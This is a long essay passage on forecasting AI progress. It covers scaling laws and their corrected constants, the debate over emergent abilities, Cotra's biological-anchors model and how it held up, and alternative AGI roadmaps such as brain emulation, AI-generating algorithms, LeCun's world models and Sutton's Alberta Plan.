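Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (roughly, the network's weights) on 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The loss fell along a power law as they increased the model's size, its data or its compute, provided that the other two weren't limiting it. Doubling the number of parameters, for instance, cut the loss by about 5%. The network's shape hardly mattered, and changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 had little effect. A developer could therefore lower the loss by using a larger model, more data and more compute, without needing a new idea.

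"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommended that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but give it only 1.8 times as much text. Several companies built very large models in this way and trained each on about 300 billion tokens.

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this advice was wrong. At DeepMind, they trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They analysed the results with three methods and found each time that model size and training data should grow in roughly equal proportion. They traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights and should fall gradually to a low value by the end of a run. Kaplan and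 colleagues had used one schedule for all runs, so models trained on less text looked worse than they would have with a schedule fitted to the length of their run.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training a model called Chinchilla. It used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but had a quarter of the parameters (70 billion instead of 280 billion) and was trained on more than four times as much text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks and scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven points higher.

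### The formula and a worked example

One of the three methods was to fit a formula to the results of all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

- **L** is the predicted loss at the end of pre-training.
- **N** is the number of parameters, and **D** is the number of training tokens.
- **E** is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every next word.
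- **A/N<sup>α</sup>** is the extra loss from the model's limited size. A sets how large it is, and α how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
- **B/D<sup>β</sup>** is the extra loss from limited training text, with B and β playing the same roles.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, with N = 7 × 10<sup>10</sup> and D = 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup>, they give

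L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Now make the model ten times larger and give it ten times as much text. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so this costs a hundred times as much compute, and the result is

L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81

The change is small because most of the 1.94 could never be removed, but the part above E has halved, from about 0.25 to 0.12. In terms of perplexity, which is e<sup>L</sup>, the first model's uncertainty is about the same as choosing among seven equally likely tokens, and the second's is about the same as choosing among six. A forecaster can't tell from the formula whether the second model can do a bookkeeper's job and the first can't.

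The constants needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the position and colour of dots in one of the original paper's charts, and found that the published formula fitted them badly. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 accounted for much of the misfit. The fitting program had also stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of summing them, which one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed. The early stop produced error bars so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. With the corrected constants, the two losses in the example are about 1.97 and 1.89.

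The corrected constants strengthen the main finding. They give an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla, whereas the published constants implied about 70. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes another check using the same chart, which again supports both equal scaling and error bars more than forty times as wide as the published ones.

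More fundamentally, very different curves can fit the same data. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four sets of training runs from earlier research and searched for curves that fitted at least as well as the one the standard procedure returns. When they extended these curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146, depending on the set. A scaling law is much more precise than anything Lenat had, but a forecaster who extends it far beyond the data should give a wide range instead of a single estimate.

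### Whether abilities arrive suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which performance did not improve as smoothly as the loss. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. For example, GPT-3 models could hardly add three-digit numbers until training compute reached about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, after which their accuracy rose sharply.

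One of their examples is Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one worked example. Its developers suspected that the design was at fault and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later did better than chance without that change. It was trained with 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about eight times GPT-3's compute. Someone writing a roadmap in 2020 might reasonably have listed a new design as a necessary stage, though this test did not require one.

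The sudden jumps in ability may come partly from how tests are scored. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo pointed out that many tests give no credit for a nearly correct answer. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit sum right with probability p, and the digits are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is p<sup>5</sup>. As p rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the score rises from 3% to 33% to 77%, so steady improvement in the underlying skill can look like a sudden jump on a chart.

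They tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they set many more questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also examined published cases of emergence in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, and found that over 92% appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

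Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. In six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already improving while the accuracy was still flat. But they also saw jumps in multiple-choice tests, where a model doesn't have to get a long string of digits right. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, made the strongest case that some jumps are real. They trained more than 30 models on the same text and compared their loss with their scores on 12 tests. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight tests the scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, the models scored no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. That figure isn't comparable with Chinchilla's 1.94, because the training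 text was different. For MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, they also measured the probability that the models gave to the right answer, which allows partial credit, and still found a threshold.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all of them. This seems right, but the dispute matters less to forecasters than it first appears. Even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about arithmetic, an employer still needs every digit to be correct, and forecasters can't use a smooth curve of partial credit to predict when a model will become useful unless they know how much partial credit is enough. If Du and colleagues are right, loss predicts performance very well once a model passes the threshold, but it gives forecasters almost no help in locating that threshold.

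Loss predicts many test scores well. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a comparison of 31 models on 12 benchmarks in which the correlation between a measure of loss and the scores was about −0.95. But at least some of the models could already do these tests, so forecasting when models will do work that none can do yet requires other evidence.

### Cotra's biological anchors

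Ajeya Cotra looked for that evidence in the human brain. In 2020, as a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, she circulated a draft report on when "transformative AI" might arrive. She defined this as AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She assumed that developers could reach it by training one very large model and running many copies of it, and she asked when they would be able to afford the training.

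The calculation has five steps:

1. Estimate how many operations the brain performs each second. Her central figure was about 10<sup>15</sup>.
2. Use this or another biological quantity, which she called an anchor, to estimate the compute needed to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020.
3. Do this for several anchors and give each a weight, according to how plausible it is.
4. Project how much compute the richest developer could afford in each future year.
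5. For each year, add up the probability that the required amount is within reach.

Two anchors count operations directly. The lifetime anchor starts from all the operations a human brain performs from birth to age 32. Cotra adjusted this total upwards, partly because engineers' first designs are usually less efficient than nature's. The evolution anchor adds up the computation in the nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons, on the assumption that an average ancestor had about as much computing power as a nematode worm.

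The other anchors take the brain's speed as the speed the model must run at, and then estimate how much training it needs:

training compute = operations per second of experience × seconds of experience per example × number of examples

The number of examples depends on how many parameters the model has. Three neural-network anchors assume the number of parameters typical of artificial networks running at that speed. The genome anchor assumes about as many as there are bytes in human DNA.

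The middle factor, which Cotra called the effective horizon length, is roughly how much experience a model needs before its developers can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. A second or so is enough when the task is guessing the next word, but running a company might require months or years. Cotra considered this factor the largest uncertainty in her model, so the three neural-network anchors cover a short horizon (up to about 17 minutes), a medium one (up to 12 days) and a long one (up to 32 years).

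The medians and weights below come from *Grokking Bioanchors*, Epoch AI's guide to the report. The dates in the last column come from a simple calculation explained after the table.

| Anchor | Median training compute (operations) | Weight | Rough date on Cotra's trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% | 2032 |
| Short horizon | 10<sup>32</sup> | 15% | 2042 |
| Genome | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% | 2045 |
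| Medium horizon | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% | 2049 |
| Long horizon | 10<sup>37</sup> | 20% | 2055 |
| Evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% | 2065 |

The remaining 10% allows for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

For the fourth step, Cotra projected three trends. The price of an operation would halve about every two and a half years. Better algorithms would halve the number of operations needed about every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, until it reached 1% of the GDP of the richest country. Together, these trends would multiply effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) by about 2.5 each year.

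At that rate, a tenfold increase in the requirement delays the date by about two and a half years. The dates in the table start from GPT-3's 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in mid-2020 and apply the same growth throughout. They leave out the limit on spending, which would delay the later dates, and the faster growth that Cotra expected before 2025, which would bring all of them forward. On these assumptions, moving from the medium horizon to the long one multiplies the requirement by more than 300 but delays the date by only six or seven years. Once spending stops growing, each further tenfold increase adds about four years.

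Cotra's full calculation also included the wide spread of possibilities around each median, and gave a probability of about 8% for transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She rounded the median to 2050. The inputs left a lot of room for judgement. According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, her best guess for 2036 was 18%, but her conservative inputs gave 2% and her aggressive ones 45%. When she released the draft in the post *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the estimates were "very much in flux" and asked readers not to circulate the key charts.

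### Whether the brain is any guide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejected the whole approach in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. Earlier forecasters had used it too, including Moravec, who in 1988 estimated the brain's computing power, projected the progress of computers and expected human-level machines by about 2010.

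Yudkowsky mainly argued that brains and AI programs use resources so differently that the amount one uses is very weak evidence of how much the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when engineers learned to supply a computer with 20 watts. He also expected someone to find a new method that needed far less compute, and thought that a smooth trend in algorithmic efficiency couldn't represent such a discovery. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), paraphrases Yudkowsky as predicting that two years before the end of the world, someone will publish another biological estimate putting AGI 30 years away.

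The joke is a little unfair to Cotra. Her report tried to show that the same method, applied in earlier years, would also have given a date around 2050, so the forecast hadn't simply been moving later as time passed. The argument about resources is harder to dismiss, because the anchors run from 10<sup>28</sup> to 10<sup>41</sup>, a factor of ten trillion, and biology doesn't settle which of them is the right comparison.

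Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, defended the model in the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but thought the method was still useful for setting limits. He argued that training one enormous model is close to the crudest way of building AI. If it would work and developers can afford it by some date, transformative AI should arrive by about that date, or sooner if someone finds a better method.

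This is a good answer to Yudkowsky's point about new methods, since a discovery that makes AI arrive early doesn't violate an upper limit, but it's a weaker answer to his point about the anchors. The limit holds only if the amount of compute is sufficient, and only the evolution anchor is large enough to make that fairly convincing. On Cotra's trends, that anchor gives a date in the second half of the century. Her median of 2050, the figure most people remembered, is a central estimate rather than a limit, and it depends on the weights she gave to the smaller anchors.

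### The forecast six years later

Cotra had finished most of the work by July 2020, a month after the release of GPT-3. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she recalls that her forecasting model's results were then close to her overall view. By August 2022 she had moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because she had lowered the bar to AI that could automate AI research, since such a system could develop the remaining capabilities.

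Later data showed that the model's biggest error was to underestimate how fast effective compute would grow. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the model's assumptions with data from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra's forecasts of spending and hardware prices were fairly close. But algorithms became about three times more efficient each year, while she had expected an improvement of about 30%. Developers also trained their models for longer, which she hadn't included. Effective compute therefore grew by a factor of 10.7 a year. Alexander puts the model's expected growth at 3.6, which is higher than the 2.5 calculated above, perhaps because Cotra expected a burst of spending before 2025.

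Cotra acknowledged that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. In that study, matching AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress, reasoning that researchers can improve quickly on a narrow, well-defined test but would have no such test for transformative AI. This assumption made her error worse, because even the original rate of about 1.7-fold a year would have been too slow.

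A blogger who writes as Nostalgebraist had anticipated the problem. He argued that an elaborate model could depend on one or two numbers, and he mentioned Cotra's thin evidence on algorithms almost in passing. He mainly criticised her assumption that hardware would keep getting cheaper, which has been much less of a problem. Marius Hobbhahn, who later headed the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the results of Cotra's model looked more certain than they were because it treated the rates of progress as single fixed numbers. Using ranges for those rates would have given early dates more probability.

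When Crox put the measured growth into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allows for AI speeding up AI research, the median moved from 2043 to 2030. The simple calculation behind the table gives similar dates: with growth of 10.7-fold a year, the short-horizon anchor gives 2029, the medium 2031, the long 2034 and evolution about 2038. All these dates assume that growth continues at the same rate. If it does, the choice of anchor, which took up most of the debate in 2021, shifts the date by only a few years. The disagreement over scaling curves that Mlodozeniec and Frei found also matters less, because a 146-fold increase in compute takes about two years at this rate, compared with more than five on Cotra's trends.

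Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates of compute-based models now fall in the 2030s. They also recommend that independent groups test the assumptions of influential models and compare their predictions with events, much as climate scientists do. Crox's review shows how useful such tests can be, since it found a specific mistake that anyone can correct.

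Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was probably too late, but the reason he stressed most, that a new method would make the calculation irrelevant, has not held so far. In early 2026 Alexander saw no such method. He thought the largest recent change, letting models compute for longer before they answer, was too small to count. Developers got further than Cotra expected mostly by improving the approach she had assumed they would use.

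The soundness of the anchors themselves is harder to check. METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, while Cotra's horizon refers to how much experience each training example must contain. Alexander mixes up the two when he thinks METR's results have ruled out the short-horizon anchor because models can already do tasks that take people seconds or minutes and AGI has not followed. Developers train today's models largely to predict the next token, which has a very short horizon in Cotra's sense, and these models can now do work that takes people hours. If anything, this is evidence for the short-horizon anchor, though developers then add reinforcement learning on longer tasks.

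The lifetime anchor has had a partial test. At the measured rate of growth, effective compute passed the anchor's median of 10<sup>28</sup> operations in about 2025, and nothing on the scale of the Industrial Revolution had happened by the end of that year. Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 5%. Effective compute is still about three years of growth away from the next anchor, the short horizon.

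## Plans that call for a different design, 2008 to 2026

Cotra assumed that developers could reach transformative AI by training one very large model with roughly the methods they already had. Other researchers think those methods lack something that extra compute won't supply, and several have published plans for building it. They disagree about what is missing. Jeff Clune wants to automate the design of AI, Yann LeCun wants a machine that can predict the physical world, and Richard Sutton wants one that never stops learning. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described a way to avoid the question by copying a human brain.

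### Copying a brain

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote the roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) after a workshop in Oxford. The idea is to scan a particular brain in great detail and build a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. Engineers would only need to know how the brain's parts connect and how each part responds to signals, not how the brain produces intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom thought this gave emulation an advantage over AI research, where nobody had a clear measure of the distance to the goal.

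The roadmap requires three capabilities:

1. **Scan.** Technicians preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each one, probably with an electron microscope.
2. **Interpret.** Software traces every neuron through the stack of images, identifies the cell types and the synapses (the junctions between neurons), and estimates how each of them behaves.
3. **Simulate.** A computer runs the resulting model, connected to a simulated body and surroundings.

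Researchers would prove the method on small animals first. The milestones start with the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, followed by a snail or an insect, a mouse or rat, a larger mammal and finally a human. Some of these milestones have clear tests. For example, researchers can train a snail before they scan it, then check whether the emulation remembers the training.

The plan depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, the assumption that details below some level don't matter. A programmer can emulate an old computer by copying what it does with its bits, without simulating the currents in its circuits. Nobody knew whether brains have such a level, or where it is. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven candidates, from whole brain regions down to quantum effects, and most of the workshop's participants expected it to be between levels 4 and 6. For each level,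 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when a computer costing $1 million could run a human brain in real time. They got the early dates by assuming that prices would fall as they had for supercomputers, and the late dates by assuming the slower trend for ordinary computers.

| Level | What the model includes | Operations per second | Early date | Late date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Connections between neurons and when each neuron fires | 10<sup>18</sup> | 2019 | 2042 |
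| 5 | Also the currents and voltages in each part of a neuron | 10<sup>22</sup> | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of chemicals there | 10<sup>25</sup> | 2044 | 2087 |

With a budget of $1 billion, the dates for level 4 move to about 2008 on the faster trend and 2023 on the slower one. The American supercomputer Frontier, which cost roughly $600 million, passed 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second in 2022, so the slower trend was about right and the faster one was well over a decade too early.

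But these dates cover only the computer. Scanning has also improved a great deal (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025). Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of several adult fruit flies, and the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm map to roughly $100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping a human's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. Mammalian neurons are also larger and more tangled, so people spend longer correcting the software's tracing. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and checking the results by hand another $7–21 billion.

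The interpretation stage has held the programme back. One of Sandberg and Bostrom's main uncertainties in 2008 was how much of a neuron's function anyone could work out from a picture of it. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still call this an unsolved challenge. The alternative is to record the neurons at work in a living animal, but no method has yet captured every electrical spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any species at once. Working out function from structure remains a serious problem even for the worm, whose wiring diagram biologists have had since 1986. Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle in 2008 to attempting to emulate an invertebrate. Models of the worm now reproduce some of its behaviours, but the field still has no standard test of whether a model counts as an emulation.

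Researchers have made more progress with the fly. The LessWrong post *notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation* describes a simulation of the entire fly brain, based on its wiring diagram, with greatly simplified neurons and no body. According to the 2025 report's key findings, which jonnonz1 reposted in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, researchers could plausibly produce a faithful emulation of an animal with under a million neurons within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. If language models or their successors reach AGI in the 2030s, emulation will almost certainly come second, though no one has shown that it can't work.

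### Algorithms that design AI

Clune (2019), then at Uber AI Labs, thought that researchers were following a plan without admitting it, which he called the "manual AI approach" in *AI-GAs*. Researchers first discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, and then someone puts them all together. He listed several dozen possible blocks, from attention mechanisms to causal reasoning, and asked how many more remained to be found. He thought combining them would be even harder, because a block that works well with some blocks may fail with others, and a machine with hundreds of interacting parts would be very hard to debug. Combining them might take a project like the Apollo programme, whereas academic science rewards small teams that publish a few papers a year.

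His alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, which starts from simple ingredients and learns how to produce general AI. It has three "pillars":

- The algorithm searches for good network architectures, which people usually design.
- It learns the learning rules themselves, an approach known as meta-learning.
- It invents the environments in which its learners train, so that they always have something new and not too difficult to learn.

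Clune expected this to work for two main reasons. In computer vision, researchers first wrote the whole system by hand, then only the visual features, and from 2012 let the network learn everything, with better results each time. He expected the design of AI to follow the same course. His other reason was that evolution, a very simple algorithm, had already produced human intelligence, which proves that such a process can succeed. But evolution used an enormous amount of computation, for which Cotra's evolution anchor gives one estimate, 10<sup>41</sup> operations, and Clune acknowledged that nobody knew how to make the process efficient enough. He thought, with "high uncertainty", that the AI-GA path was somewhat more likely to arrive first.

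All three pillars have since produced results. In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that a program had discovered a reinforcement-learning rule that beat the best hand-designed ones on Atari games. That August the company showed Genie 3, which turns a written description into a world that an agent can explore. Clune regarded the environments as the hardest and least studied pillar, so Genie 3 may be the more important of these two results. Also in 2025, Clune and colleagues presented the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program and keeps a growing archive of versions to build on. Its score on a benchmark of real software repairs rose from 20% to 50%. However, it changed only the program around the language model, not the model's weights.

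Language models followed neither of Clune's paths. Their designers chose a handful of blocks by hand, including attention and a few others from his list, and then enlarged the result without having to combine hundreds. Some of what he wanted to engineer also emerged without being designed. GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, but it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, which its developers described as a form of meta-learning. Clune was too pessimistic about simple designs made by hand. He may still be right about the later stages, now that AI companies plan to have language models do the research he wanted to automate.

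### LeCun's model of the world

LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) starts from a comparison with people. A teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours, while self-driving systems need vastly more practice. LeCun's explanation is that the teenager already has a model of how the world works, and can imagine that turning the wheel near a cliff will end badly without having to try it. He proposed a machine with six modules:

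- **Perception** estimates the current state of the world from the senses.
- **The world model** predicts what will happen next, including the results of possible actions.
- **The cost module** calculates how bad a state is. One part contains fixed drives, comparable to pain or hunger, and another learns to predict future costs.
- **The actor** proposes actions.
- **Short-term memory** stores past, present and predicted states with their costs.
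- **The configurator** adjusts the other five for the task at hand.

To plan, the actor proposes a series of actions, the world model predicts the results, and the cost module scores them. The actor changes the series until the predicted cost is low. The machine then carries out the first action or two, observes the result and plans again.

The most original part is how the world model learns. A program that predicts every pixel of the next video frame has to guess how each leaf on a tree will move, which is impossible and mostly useless. LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts a summary instead. One network turns the present scene *x* into a list of numbers s<sub>x</sub>, another turns the later scene *y* into s<sub>y</sub>, and a predictor tries to get from the first to the second. In its simplest form, training reduces

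error = ‖s<sub>y</sub> − predictor(s<sub>x</sub>, z)‖<sup>2</sup>

where z stands for whatever the present scene leaves open, such as which way a car will turn at a junction. The networks are free to drop the leaves from the summary and keep the car. They could also cheat by giving every scene the same summary, which would make the error zero and the summary worthless. Developers therefore need an extra rule that forces the summaries to stay informative. LeCun also wanted to stack several such models, with the higher ones making vaguer predictions over longer periods. He set no milestones or dates, and left the configurator largely unexplained.

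Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, is the best-known test of the idea. Its developers trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. It could then control arms in laboratories that were not in its training data. Given a picture of the desired result, it planned the movements, and in 65–80% of attempts it picked up an unfamiliar object and put it down elsewhere. This is evidence that a machine can learn mostly by watching and then plan with what it has learned. But for longer tasks the researchers had to supply pictures of the intermediate steps, whereas LeCun's hierarchy of models was meant to work out those steps itself. On a test of physical plausibility that Meta released at the same time, leading video models did little better than chance at spotting impossible events, while people did well.

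LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026. That month he and colleagues also published *LeWorldModel*, which simplifies the rule against identical summaries. The resulting model is small enough to train on one graphics chip in a few hours, which makes the method easier to study. The model handles simple simulated control tasks, but this does not show that the method leads to general intelligence.

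### The Alberta Plan

Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his part in founding modern reinforcement learning, identifies a different gap, which is that a language model's weights stop changing when its developers release it. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) proposes an agent with no separate training period. It senses, acts, learns and plans at every moment, guided only by a reward signal from its surroundings. Like LeCun's machine, it plans with a learned model of the world, but its design is built around action and reward, whereas LeCun wants most learning to come from observation.

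Their reason is that the world is far too complicated for any agent to learn in advance. An agent can have only a rough model of it, and should keep adjusting that model to the part of the world it happens to be in. The plan for building such an agent has twelve steps:

| Steps | What researchers would build |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A learner that continually improves its predictions, first with fixed inputs ("features") and then with new features it constructs |
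| 3–4 | The same for events that unfold over time, and then for choosing actions |
| 5–6 | Versions for tasks that never end, where the aim is a high average reward |
| 7 | Planning for the same aim |
| 8 | A first complete prototype, which predicts one moment ahead |
| 9 | Better ways to choose what to think about and what to explore |
| 10 | A second prototype, which sets itself subtasks and plans in larger units |
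| 11 | A third prototype, called Oak, which keeps replacing the ideas that turn out to be useless |
| 12 | An agent that increases the abilities of a person or another agent |

Step 1 looks almost trivial, but Sutton thinks most of the later steps depend on it. The learner predicts a number *y* by adding up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. When it sees the right answer y\*, it changes each weight by the rule

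w<sub>i</sub> ← w<sub>i</sub> + α<sub>i</sub> (y\* − y) x<sub>i</sub>

where x<sub>i</sub> is the input, adjusted to a standard scale, and α<sub>i</sub> is the step size, or learning rate, for that weight. In the standard method an expert sets one step size for every weight. Sutton and colleagues want the machine to learn a separate one for each. Suppose that two inputs both equal 1 and the prediction is too low by 1. With step sizes of 0.1 and 0.001, the first weight rises by 0.1 and the second by only 0.001. If the second weight holds something the machine learned long ago and still needs, that knowledge is nearly untouched.

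Steps 10 and 11 are about abstraction. The agent takes a feature it has found useful, such as being near a door, and makes reaching it a subtask. It learns how to get there and what usually happens as a result, then plans with "go to the door" as a single move rather than hundreds of small ones. In Oak the agent also keeps checking which of these moves help its planning and drops the rest to make room for new ones.

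Sutton and colleagues are unusually frank about the limits of a roadmap. They call all research plans "suspect and provisional", expect to depart from the order of their steps, and say the last steps are the least concrete. They chose the order to meet each hard problem early and in its simplest form. The plan covers "the next 5–10 years", so it ends sometime between 2027 and 2032.

The work is behind that schedule. The team lost its main base when DeepMind closed its Alberta office in 2023, and Sutton then planned a non-profit institute to carry out the plan, as Taproot Edmonton reported in *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* (2023). He later worked at Keen Technologies, games programmer John Carmack's start-up. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left in July 2026 to found Oak Lab with his former student Khurram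 Javed. In the Sequoia Capital conversation *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton identified continual deep learning with step 2, called it almost the most important step, and said he hoped to achieve it "in the next couple years".

The best result so far came in 2024, when Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues published a study in *Nature* of networks that have to keep learning. They gave an ordinary network one image-recognition task after another. It gradually lost its ability to learn, and its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a far simpler method. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly replaces a few little-used units with new random ones, and networks trained this way kept learning.

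This finding is solid, but it addresses only the loss of the ability to learn new things. Catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning destroys old knowledge, is a separate problem. Sutton says that forgetting is "totally curable" if each weight has its own learned step size, but nobody has yet demonstrated this in a network the size of a leading language model. Javed adds that developers couldn't apply the method to an existing model and would have to train a new one from scratch.

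Other researchers also find continual learning difficult. *Position* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that RMSProp and Adam, two of the most widely used training methods, adapt their step sizes badly even in a simple continual-learning problem. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) points out that most continual-learning methods need to know when one task ends and the next begins. Outside the laboratory nobody provides this information, so the methods perform worse or need an extra mechanism to detect the change.

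### The Era of Experience

In April 2025 Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, made a broader version of the argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. The paper describes three eras of AI. In the era of simulation, programs such as AlphaGo learned by playing games with fixed rules. In the era of human data, language models learned from what people had written. Silver and Sutton think this approach can't take AI far beyond what people already know, and that high-quality text is running out. In the coming era of experience, they expect agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

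They expect such agents to differ from chatbots in four ways. An agent will have one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, instead of separate short conversations. It will act in the world directly as well as through text. Its rewards will come from measured results rather than a person's opinion of its answer. A fitness assistant, for example, might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep. And it will be able to reason in ways that don't imitate human thought.

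Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated around 100 million more by trial and error, with a program checking each one. Leading developers now use the same basic method on language models, rewarding them for correct proofs and working code. The part of the forecast about measured rewards has therefore largely come true in fields where a computer can check the answer, but the part about a years-long stream of experience, which is central to the Alberta Plan, has not.

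Silver and Sutton present these agents as a successor to language models. In practice, developers have combined the two, using text in pre-training and experience in post-training. Sutton accepts that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", but he objects that the learning stops.

### Whether present designs suffice

Many researchers shared at least some of these doubts in 2025. That March, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey. Of the 475 respondents, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Respondents had chosen to take part, and most worked at universities, so the figure is not a reliable estimate for the whole field. The survey probably under-represents people at the companies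 that train the largest models, who know the most about those models but also have the most reason to be optimistic.

A bigger problem is that "current AI approaches" could mean only training larger models on more text, or it could also include reinforcement learning, tools, and search through many possible answers. Developers had begun to rely on all of these by the time AAAI published the survey. The respondents may well be right on the narrow reading, but their answer then has little bearing on the systems that companies now build.

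On the broad reading, the mathematics of 2026 counts strongly against them. In December Google DeepMind proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s in number theory. Radar Digital reported that a team of AI agents, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, did the work with an internal version of Gemini 4, and that a computer checked the main theorems. A language model is only one part of such a system, but it proposes the ideas. The proof shows that this family of designs can do more than repeat what people have already written.

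In the Sequoia conversation, Sutton answers that mathematics and board games are special because the machine already has a perfect model of them. The rules of Go specify exactly what each move does, and a proof checker does the same for each step of a proof. In ordinary life an agent has to learn how the world responds, and he finds almost no examples of a machine that learns such a model and then plans with it. He estimates that fluent use of language is "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence".

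The first half of this answer is good, because a system that can try a million steps and have each one checked has an advantage that managers and nurses lack. The second half is too strong. MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind program that Silver worked on, learned its own model of Go, chess and Atari games and planned with it, and V-JEPA 2 did something similar with robot arms. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to abstractions that a machine has discovered for itself, which is easier to defend.

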